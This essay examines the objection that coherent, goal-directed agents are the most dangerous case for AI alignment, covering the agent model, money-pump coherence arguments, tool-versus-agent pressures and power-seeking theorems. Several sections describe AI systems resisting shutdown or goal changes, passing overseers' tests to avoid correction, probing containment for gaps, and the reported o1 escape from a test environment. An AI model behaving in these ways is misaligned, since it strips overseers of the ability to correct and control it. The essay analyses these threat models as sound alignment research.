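# The objection that goal-directed agents remain the dangerous worst case for alignment

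## The agent model, the proposal to move beyond it, and the objection

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Much of its theory models such a system as an agent, which takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them by a fixed rule. Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on this model, and a few want to replace it. The objection to replacing it is that training, competition and design all tend to produce systems that pursue goals consistently, and that a very capable system of this kind with the wrong goal is the worst possible result of AI research. On this view, researchers who abandon the agent model also stop analyzing the case that matters most.

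Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "agent" means, and people use the word for several different things.

### The agent model

The agent model divides the world in two, an agent and its environment. Observations pass from the environment to the agent, and actions pass back. Alex Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, gives a robot vacuum cleaner as a case where this works well. The environment is a floor with obstacles on it. The observations are bump signals, which arrive when the machine touches a wall, and the actions are commands that turn the left and right wheels forwards or backwards at different speeds. Between them sits the policy, the rule that settles which action follows which observations. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the observations and a₁, a₂ and so on the actions, the policy is a function π such that

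aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

In words, what the wheels do now depends on every bump and every turn so far. Unlike the actions and observations, π has no time subscript. This reflects the fixed-policy assumption that the rule stays the same while the environment changes and the history grows.

The agent model allows for learning, since the rule for learning can itself be part of π. The vacuum may behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday because it has a longer record of bumps and may have learned where the sofa is. Changes that bypass the channels are a problem for the model, as when an engineer installs new software, a memory chip fails, or the machine does something that alters its own hardware.

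A lot of existing theory rests on the assumption that an agent's policy is fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's values from their behaviour. If those values could change freely from one step to the next, any behaviour would fit some story about values, and the method would have nothing to infer. Flint argues that a model in which actions could rewrite any part of the policy would also break the basic theorems of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the conclusions that economists draw from the rational actor. He takes this as a reason to treat the fixed policy as part of the agent model itself rather than as a detail to be patched.

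The agent model doesn't require an agent to be good at anything or to have a goal. As Flint points out, a robot that drives forward until it hits a wall and then stops is an agent in this sense. Dovetail, a group that studies agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), uses a stricter definition. Its wiki page *Agent* lists five parts: a boundary with the environment, channels for input and output, a model of the world, some representation of values, and a mechanism such as planning that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The wall-seeking robot has at most the first two. The word also has a commercial sense. Despite its title, *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) is about the language-model systems that companies sell as "coding agents" and "AI co-scientists", and about where automation ends and agency begins. A chatbot with no tools fits the agent model just as well as a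 coding agent does, because it takes in text and produces text.

### The proposal to move beyond it

In April 2021 Flint published two essays on consecutive days. The first and shorter one warned against over-using the agent model to understand "entities that exert influence over the future". Humans are the obvious example, since much of what will happen on and around the Earth can be predicted by attending to eight billion people and ignoring most of the remaining matter. The agent model is one way of looking at such entities. Flint argued that researchers had come to use it as their only way, which left them no good way to tell which features belong to the entities and which to the model. He did not claim there that the model was bad, but he wanted a second way of looking at these entities for comparison and asked his readers what it might be.

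In an essay published the next day, Flint argues against the agent model itself. He lists twelve pitfalls and traces most of them to the fixed-policy assumption. For example, designers who assume that a powerful AI must contain an unchangeable decision procedure may build one and overlook the alternatives. He concludes that "we should be seeking a post-agent model", not just an additional model to use alongside the agent model.

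The phrase marks a break with the work that inspired Flint, *Embedded Agency* (2019) by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. That paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment from which it is cleanly separate, much as a video game player is separate from the game. Flint summarises the differences that Demski and Garrabrant found between this model and a real machine. Nobody has marked out in advance which parts of the world count as the machine's inputs and outputs. The machine is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. Its actions may change the machine itself, and it is made of the same stuff as everything around it. Demski and Garrabrant treat these differences as problems for a better theory of agency to solve. Flint concludes, more radically, that the agent is the wrong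 place to start.

He still calls the agent model exceptionally powerful, deliberately leaves its merits out of the essay, and offers no finished replacement. The objection that he throws away the study of agents is therefore aimed at a slightly stronger claim than the one he made. Adding a second frame takes time but has no other downside.

Other writers have since come closer to the stronger view. In *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype*, the pseudonymous alignment writer DragonGod doubts that "agent" is the "true name" of whatever will shape humanity's long-term future, and prefers to speak of the foundations of intelligent systems. Gardner and Baulin (2025) question whether AI research needs the concept of an agent, because they find it ambiguous and modelled too closely on human beings. The essay *models of society are built on models of agents*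 announces a proposal to treat agents as processes, flows that can merge, split and redraw their own boundaries. Of the three, this proposal comes closest to describing what could replace the agent model.

Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services is an older alternative to the agent model. It concerns what people will build, whereas Flint's proposal concerns how to describe it, so one can accept either without the other. *Comments on CAIS* summarises Drexler's prediction that developers will build many services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources, before they build any single system that optimizes without limit, if they ever do. Combined, the services, some of which may well be agents, could outperform people across a wide range of tasks.

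### Terms

Optimization pressure is any process that favours systems scoring better on some measure. Training exerts it by adjusting a neural network towards higher reward, a market by bankrupting firms that lose money, and a designer by throwing out vacuum cleaner prototypes that leave dust behind. A system able to modify itself could exert it on its own code.

A system is goal-directed if it keeps steering toward an outcome when circumstances change or obstacles appear. A robot vacuum that finds another way to a dirty patch after someone moves a chair into its path is goal-directed in a small way, while a robot that stops at a wall is not.

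Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences. A robot vacuum is not fully coherent if it leaves the kitchen for the hall, the hall for the bedroom, and the bedroom for the kitchen, each time because it ranks the next room higher. Each choice makes sense on its own, but no single ranking of the rooms fits all three.

The usual standard of perfect coherence is the maximization of expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

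EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

Here a is the option, x runs over the outcomes, p(x | a) is the probability of x given a, and u(x) is the value of x. Suppose the vacuum values each clean room at 1. A risky route gives it a 50% chance of cleaning ten rooms and a 50% chance of getting stuck and cleaning none, while a safe route gives it four rooms for certain. The risky route has an expected utility of 5 and the safe one has 4, so a maximizer takes the risky route. Below, a coherent agent is a goal-directed system whose choices are close to those of such a maximizer. The definition only requires them to be close because no physical machine could compute the sum over every outcome.

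Structural failure is serious harm that arises from the interaction of many systems and institutions, none of which aims at it. The standard example is a bank run. A few depositors withdraw their money, others see this and do the same, and the bank fails even though every depositor would have preferred it to survive. *Models of society are built on models of agents* gives the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" as the machine equivalent, in which simple trading algorithms took the place of the depositors.

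### The objection in four premises

With these terms the objection looks like this:

1. Optimization pressure tends to produce coherent agents.
2. Coherent agents with the wrong goals cause the most catastrophic outcomes.
3. Researchers cannot analyse those outcomes without agent models.
4. The worst case has the first claim on research effort.

If all four premises hold, a research programme that drops agent models abandons the work that should come first. This version of the objection is a reconstruction. None of the writers whose claims supply the premises asserts all of it, and in several places the premises are stronger than the claims they draw on.

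Dovetail supplies one argument for premise 1, that optimization pressure tends to produce coherent agents. The group's page *Agents are dangerous* describes a system that learns about the world from observation and at some point comes to model itself. It can then consider changing its own architecture. If it realizes that a design closer to an ideal utility maximizer would pick better actions by its current values, it has a reason to rebuild itself that way. Since this reason holds for almost any values, Dovetail's researchers call the ideal structure instrumentally convergent, meaning useful for many different ends. The argument assumes a system that already weighs outcomes against values, and leaves open whether training would produce one.

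Thane Ruthenis closes that gap in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) by arguing that the large AI companies want systems that can steer the world at least as well as humans can, and that they will find and remove whatever feature of current designs prevents this. He also thought at the time that language models would stay safe at any scale and would never make great scientific discoveries, but his point about what the companies want doesn't depend on either judgement.

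Ruthenis and Dovetail also partly support premise 2. Dovetail argues that a general-purpose planner can aim at anything its model of the world can represent, and that the danger of any particular agent depends on its capabilities and values. Ruthenis argues from human history that people deceive and outmanoeuvre one another over quite small differences in values, that cleverer people do it better, and that a system well above the human range could do it to everybody. He considers cheap mass surveillance and other misuse serious, but ranks them below an agent that plots its way to killing everyone. He does not, however, compare that agent with structural failure, and the word "most" in premise 2 requires such a comparison. On the pages where Dovetail explains its focus, it claims only that the properties of agents are "a major source of the danger".

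Dovetail's *Agent* again gives the best support for premise 3, that the analysis requires agent models. A system that reliably pushes the world toward some outcome in many different environments must find out which environment it is in, hold some model of it, and choose accordingly, because actions that help in one environment would backfire in another. So anyone who fully describes the danger will have described an agent, whatever they call it. A commenter makes a more practical argument in reply to *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, a post that criticises the maximizer as a picture of dangerous AI. The commenter grants that the picture gets too much attention, but says this is because nobody has a good formalism for goal-directed systems that is weaker than expected-utility maximization, so nobody really knows how to reason about the weaker kind. That is a fair reason to keep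 using agent models for now, but it doesn't show that the analysis cannot be done without them.

Premise 4 has the least support. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay describes a system with a complicated goal, which has to act in situations that no simulation captures well and is capable enough for its mistakes to be catastrophic. The commenter writes that this scenario "must be addressed eventually", if only because careless developers may build such a system and others will need a defence against it. This doesn't show that the scenario must be addressed first, so anyone who holds premise 4 has to add a further argument, most likely worst-case reasoning, which means planning on the assumption that whatever could go wrong will go wrong.

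With that addition, premise 1 can be much weaker than it looks, because a researcher who reasons from the worst case needs only the possibility of a coherent agent. But the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 4, which must justify prioritizing this possibility over other terrible ones.

The argument also shifts from coherent agents in premise 2, which are things in the world, to agent models in premise 3, which are descriptions and also fit the robot that stops at the wall. Someone could reject the fixed policy and the split between agent and environment and still study systems that steer hard toward a goal, if those systems can be described another way. Flint's earlier account of optimization tries to do without the split.

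The objectors hold that capable systems will tend to become coherent agents and that alignment research has to keep such agents at its centre. Others doubt this, arguing that systems can become more capable without becoming more coherent, and may even become less so, as Sohl-Dickstein (2023) concluded from a comparison of animals, people, organizations and machine-learning models. A third group is more worried about structural failure, in which many interacting systems could cause a catastrophe with no single agent behind it.

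Critics of the agent model can still take AI risk seriously. *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* rejects the maximizer as a model of the threat, but its author still plans to work on existential risk from AI, because in their view the risk never depended on maximizers. Studying agents can also be useful to people concerned with whole societies. *Models of society are built on models of agents* predicts that AI will upset the assumptions behind economic and political forecasting, and concludes that forecasters need at least an approximate theory of what an agent is.

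## The case that optimization produces coherent agents and that these are the most dangerous

The argument that optimization pressure produces coherent agents usually starts with an agent that loses money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, and it accepts. It then trades C and a dollar for B, and B and a dollar for A. It now has A again but is 3 dollars poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump. The robot vacuum that circles between kitchen, hall and bedroom has the same problem, but it loses battery charge instead of money.

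This trader cannot exploit an agent with a consistent ranking. If the agent pays only to move up the ranking, it stops paying when it reaches the top.

### From money pumps to expected utility

Avoiding cycles is a long way from maximizing expected utility. The bridge between them is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem makes four assumptions about these preferences:

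- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a given chance of L to the same chance of M when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.

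If all four hold, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ p(x | L) · u(x) ≥ Σ p(x | M) · u(x)

The agent therefore chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. Its utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent values, so someone who maximizes expected stamps satisfies its conditions as well as someone who maximizes expected happiness.

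The cycle of A, B and C violates transitivity. A similar trick works against an agent that violates independence. Suppose the agent prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, but prefers a coin flip for Paris to a coin flip for Rome. It holds a ticket that gives it Rome on heads and nothing on tails. A trader can take its money however the coin lands. The trader first swaps the agent's ticket for one that gives it Paris on heads, and charges a dollar for the swap. If the coin lands tails, the agent is a dollar poorer. If it lands heads, the trader offers Rome in exchange for Paris and another dollar. The agent accepts, and has paid 2 dollars for the holiday that its first ticket would have given it for free.

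The objectors infer that optimization will remove such weaknesses. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney traces this inference to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is open to sure losses, and that optimization penalizes sure losses, so a sufficiently optimized agent will look like a maximizer. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, and other critics dispute whether the losses are sure.

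### How the pressure could reach real systems

Losses from incoherent preferences make an agent more coherent only if someone or something notices them and acts on them. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this could happen. An agent may reform its own preferences because it sees the losses they cause. Designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may make the agent more coherent. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones. Grace works out only the case of self-reform and expects the others to be similar.

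Her example is an imaginary assistant that buys gym memberships. It agrees to a basic membership at $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, then takes a $1 discount in return for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the assistant cares about both the gym and the money but weighs them differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to settle on one rate of exchange. Dovetail makes a more ambitious version of this argument, about a system that rebuilds itself as a better maximizer.

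The user also has a reason to fix the assistant, even in cases where the assistant has no reason to fix itself. Grace imagines an AI that will pay $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays, working for someone who refuses to pay $13 on any day. The AI may be perfectly consistent, since it could value red balls more on Tuesdays. But the AI and its user have together spent money they could have used better, so the user will want to change the AI. Makers and users therefore push AI towards coherence with what they want, which is good for alignment as far as it works.

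Grace wrote partly in answer to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground is a perfect maximizer if it values exactly that sequence of twitches. If so, an observer would seem unable to predict anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

Grace has two answers. The first is that preferences are more than a summary of behaviour. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the argument is over. In the same way, an agent whose inner parts conflict has a reason to change, even if an outsider can explain everything it has done so far. The second answer is that coherence can make some behaviour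 more likely without making any behaviour impossible. If an agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride dolphins. The result is much like the old agent, but less wasteful. Waste keeps incoherent systems from getting very far, as when a company goes through three chief executives who each undo part of the last one's work. Grace guesses that agents which become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed as well.

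She offers this as a guess and says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It also isn't obvious that it applies to a system with nothing resembling preferences. Her argument therefore indicates the direction of the pressure, but an objector who wants to establish premise 1 also needs a reason to think the pressure is strong.

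### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2023), argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that success at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are more or less the same fact. If he is right, the pressure towards goal-directed systems is as strong as the demand for systems that can finish a big job.

His examples of long tasks are novel large-scale engineering projects and a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. Nobody can write a complete plan for such a task in advance, because later steps depend on what goes wrong in earlier ones. If each stage of a project can turn out in ten ways, a full plan for six stages has a million branches. The practical alternative is to keep the target fixed and work out the next step as each obstacle appears. A system that switches targets whenever it meets an obstacle will rarely reach its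 original one.

Soares says a system that keeps returning to its target wants things "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about feelings or inner states. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to speak of its goals. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, because it wins however its opponent moves. Wanting in this sense is the same thing as goal-directedness, and it comes in degrees.

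He rejected the view that the mildness of language models had refuted the old worries about agents. He argued that the models of 2023 didn't pursue much because they couldn't yet accomplish much over long stretches. A reader who reviewed the post wrote that the models' lack of effort at long-term goals is a relief in conversations about safety but a problem in conversations about building an AI that can found a company, and that engineers are working on it.

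There is some evidence for a related link. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used simple exercises to test persistence, dexterity and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on an adaptability exercise from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of software engineering problems. The results are preliminary, and an exercise in adapting to change is only a rough measure of wanting.

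Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system that learns to pursue something during training need not pursue what its trainers intended. Humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends. These desires used to produce descendants, but the invention of birth control made it clear that descendants had never been the goal. By analogy, Soares expects an AI's goals to be a messy mix of things that went along with success in training.

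Soares relies on what he calls a near-tautology, that a system which completes long projects despite surprises keeps steering towards their completion. This is hard to deny, but his critics object that the system may do so only while the project lasts, and only towards whatever its user last asked for. Persistence also doesn't imply coherence, since a builder who never gives up on a house may still have cyclic preferences about lunch. Soares gives good grounds for expecting goal-directed systems, but expecting coherent ones still requires something like Grace's argument about waste.

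### Why tools tend to become agents

Developers might hope to avoid goal-directed systems by building ones that only give advice. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, suggested distinguishing tools from agents. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore.

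Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs will lose out to agents, mainly because people slow the tools down. Suppose a machine takes one second to make a decision and a person takes one second to check it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If engineers cut the machine's time to a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes the process 101 times as fast, because it then takes 0.01 seconds instead of 1.01. The faster the machine becomes, the larger the proportional delay from keeping a person in the loop. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that had people check each trade would be at a crippling disadvantage.

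Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Customers also rarely want advice for its own sake. Someone who looks up a route would usually rather get to the destination without driving. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the shift to agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

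He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find a material's melting point to within one degree, in a range of a thousand degrees. If it tests temperatures at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs ten. Gwern cites a similar result, in which the number of examples required for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Choosing what to learn from can also determine whether a system learns at all. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess can improve on it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then rose from professional to superhuman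 strength by playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. When an agent would gain nothing by acting, it can refrain and so behave as a tool. Given enough data to learn when to refrain, it therefore matches the tool in those cases and outperforms it wherever acting helps.

Some of these arguments support premise 1 better than others. Many of the "actions" in Gwern's essay take place inside a program, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how large a step to take in training. They help the program learn better, but picking its own test temperatures does not by itself move a system toward steering the world. The argument from speed and convenience does concern actions in the world, and it gives premise 1 most of its support. But it is an economic forecast, and Drexler, whose book Gwern lists as further reading, forecast the opposite.

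*Tools want to become agents* adds that when the owner of a powerful tool asks it for the most effective plan to reach a goal with the available resources, the best plan may well be to let the tool act. The tool is itself one of those resources, and may be the best of them.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a more guarded version of the same conclusion. He argues that people who want AI for business, military and political purposes will want it to plan strategically, which includes recognizing and using sources of real-world power. But he warns that the argument can prove too much. Someone might wrongly conclude that a squirrel burying nuts has a plan for the winter, because planning is useful and useful abilities appear.

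### What the companies are trying to build

Ruthenis uses the companies' aims to answer anyone who takes comfort from the good behaviour of present models. He says the theoretical arguments concern generally intelligent systems that can optimize the world on their own as people can, and do it better. They were never about AI systems as such, which include hand-written bots in shooting games that nobody worries about. Ruthenis holds that any system of the kind the arguments concern would be close to a game-theoretic agent, with the failures that this makes possible, and that present models are by-products of the companies' attempts to build one. On this view, a present model's acceptance of correction is weak evidence about the system its makers ultimately hope to build.

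The reply's claim about the companies is well supported. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also says that laboratories are trying to make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and because users want it. Accepting this doesn't require believing a theorem about money pumps. If companies deliberately build systems that pursue goals across long projects, premise 1 can be true even if optimization doesn't naturally tend to produce such systems.

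The part about the systems themselves is more doubtful. Ruthenis says that a real counterargument would have to show that something can optimize the world in a general way without being the kind of agent the arguments describe. He hasn't seen one, and he suspects that someone may eventually prove that no such thing can exist, but nobody has done so yet. He also applies the claim to people, who he says succeed at long-term goals they have clarified and pursue doggedly, and fail when they flip between passions from day to day. Most readers will recognize this pattern, but it is far from enough to show that successful people are close to maximizers.

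Ruthenis's reply also weakens the objectors' own evidence. If the good behaviour of present models is no evidence about future agents, then their bad behaviour isn't much evidence either. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Someone who fully accepts Ruthenis's reply can use this as an illustration, but not as proof of what future agents will do.

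### Why a coherent agent would be hard to stop

According to premise 2, coherent agents with the wrong goals cause the most catastrophic outcomes. One reason is that they search for gaps in whatever contains them. If engineers have blocked 999 of the thousand ways out of a test environment, an accident that picks a way at random gets out once in a thousand times. A system that steers towards something outside will try one way after another, or work out which one is open, so safety margins that protect well against accidents can be worthless against it. This holds even if the system doesn't value escape for its own sake, since o1 left its environment in the course of doing its job.

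Correction raises a similar problem. Engineers normally make a machine safe by watching it fail and repairing it. But if a system has learned to get around obstacles to its target, the people who try to switch it off are obstacles too. As Soares writes to them, "you're just another wrench" in the system's plans. Changing the system's goal is no easier. If an agent that maximizes paperclips lets someone make it minimize them, the world will probably contain fewer paperclips, so by its present goal it should prevent the change. An agent that understands how its overseers test it also has a reason to pass the tests, since passing helps it avoid correction.

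Coherence makes all of this worse, for the reason Grace gave in her argument about waste. Two drivers who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other won't get far in either direction. A powerful system with conflicting aims would do damage, but it would undo some of its own work and might well leave the safeguards alone half the time. A coherent agent's actions all push the same way. So if two systems have the same abilities and equally bad goals, the coherent one should be more dangerous.

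This argument matters much only if many goals, rather than a few odd ones, lead to conflict with humans. The objectors think they do because of instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an agent wants, it can usually get more of it if it keeps running, keeps its goals and has plenty of resources. Most of the usual examples of these instrumental goals are forms of power.

### A toy case

Suppose a machine can shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, the world ends up in one final state. If it stays on, it can choose among three others. An outsider who knows nothing about the machine's goals might model them by drawing four numbers, one for each final state, independently from the same continuous distribution. The machine chooses the state with the highest number. Ties have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest number, so staying on is best in 3 of 4 draws.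 If staying on let the machine choose among 99 final states instead of three, it would be best in 99 of 100 draws.

The machine stays on because staying on leads to more of the outcomes it might want. It doesn't need a fear of death or a taste for survival, which would have to show up as an especially low number for shutdown. This result depends on the machine looking ahead. If it cares only about the next moment, it compares two draws instead of four, one for being shut down and one for being on, and each is higher half the time.

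The agent may also take risks to stay on. Suppose it values shutdown at 6, the best of the other three states at 9, and destruction, which may result from resisting shutdown, at 0. If p is the probability of destruction, the agent does better to resist whenever (1 − p) · 9 is greater than 6, so it will accept any risk below one in three.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that the pattern holds far beyond this example. The paper works with finite Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. These have finitely many states and actions, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later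 rewards count. The agent follows an optimal policy, which collects as much discounted reward as possible. Shah, whose doubts about coherence Grace answered, is a co-author of the paper, which contains the best-known formal result about power-seeking.

They define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there on average, across a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

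Here V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can expect from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step. If the numbers in the toy case are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the machine can step to any of the three other final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

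The proof depends on symmetry. Suppose the four final states have the values 9, 5, 2 and 1. These values can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them and one of the other states gets it in 18, so staying on is best three times as often. The same count works for any four different values. Turner and colleagues extend this to environments in which one branch contains a copy of another and something more. Each way of distributing rewards that makes the smaller branch best has a matching way, with some rewards swapped, that makes the larger branch best, so the larger branch is best in at least as many cases.

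The main theorem of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average reward depends only on where it finally settles, which may be a single state or a cycle of states. If one collection of places to settle contains a copy of another, and some further technical conditions hold, most reward functions lead the agent into the larger collection. The agent will therefore tend not to settle in any particular state. A robot may still pause in the middle of a room, because it can leave again, but it will tend to avoid shutdown, which it cannot leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to turn away, including many that have nothing to do with the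 score.

The theorems apply to harmless ways of keeping options open as well as dangerous ones. For example, they suggest that a robot will tend not to smash a vase in its path, because it couldn't restore the vase.

"Most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, but real designers try to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that it may be difficult. They also assume perfect optimizers in a finite world that the agents can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely observe everything. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality. They show that the tendency requires only a decision-maker whose settings could be changed to direct it at one outcome as easily as at another. Any procedure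 that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes qualifies, even if it does not choose the best.

The theorems do not cover the large step from avoiding shutdown to taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes them for not arguing for this at length, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that instrumental convergence predicts catastrophic resistance to shutdown only with substantial further assumptions.

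### Power and near-absolute power

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea without the assumptions about rewards. His agents maximize expected utility in decision trees, but their utility function can be anything. He treats power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. He then considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. If one option leaves the agent every lottery that another would, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first option. If the first option widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

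Survival fits this picture fairly well, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing too. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves a limit that applies to these cases.

Tarsney's proof uses an example with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, expects 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and only 5/6 from the other option. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 from ruling something out and 1/2 from raising the probability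 of its favourite. Without some knowledge of the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives more power in a sense that would predict its choice, and he shows that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem.

The limit matters less when absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximizes expected utility can do better, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that if future systems have a good chance of getting it, most will be tempted to try unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. He thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has such tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

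This is probably the best version of the case for premise 2, but it still requires that the agent's power reduce human power. Tarsney shows that this need not happen with the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. People and a misaligned AI would presumably be less accommodating, and when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power tends to limit another's. The case also requires that developers cannot reliably train the tendency out before they release the system, and Tarsney takes no firm position on how hard that will be.

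An agent's reasons to seek power also depend on its environment. If one system has a real prospect of controlling everything, nearly any goal gives it a reason to try. But if many powerful systems and institutions hold each other in check, as the most powerful people do today, a bid for power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may want. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use in predicting what the agent will do.

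## The doubts that optimization leads to coherent, power-seeking agents

Critics have attacked nearly every step in the argument from money pumps to power-seeking agents. They contend that the arguments for premise 1 prove much less than people think. Most of them don't claim that dangerous agents are impossible, and some expect developers to build them.

### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah's objection to the coherence arguments rests on a short construction. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be the machine's next action. Then define

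U(h, a) = 1 if the machine's policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise

and add up the values over time. The robot that drives forward until it hits a wall and then stops earns 1 for each step forward and 1 for each moment it stands at the wall. A robot that did anything else would earn less, so the wall-seeking robot is a perfect maximizer of this function. So is every other object in the universe, as *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* notes.

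The construction works for any policy if U is changed to give 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy. Without this change, the robot can sometimes score more by departing. Suppose the policy takes the robot over the edge of a staircase at step 3, which destroys it and leaves it with 3 points. If the robot swerved at step 3 instead, it would lose one point, but it could then follow the policy for another hundred steps and finish with 102.

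The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern still restricts how preferences fit together, but not what they are about. An agent that cares only about which city it is in gains nothing by paying to travel in a circle, but one that cares about whole histories may want the trip. Grace gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger, who bought one ticket to Paris and another to come home. The passenger wanted to see Paris for a while and then leave, so buying both tickets wasn't a mistake.

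Shah also makes the point with an AI that can predict perfectly what will follow from each of its actions. Perfect prediction wouldn't make the AI any safer, so a sound argument for danger should apply to it too. But this AI never faces a lottery, and most of the theorem's assumptions are about lotteries. The rest require only that if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C, which is no reason to think it will take over the world. Shah regards the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. A record of an agent's choices between every two of 100 outcomes has 4,950 entries, while a consistent agent's choices can be recorded as a ranking of the 100 outcomes, and that ranking can be in any order.

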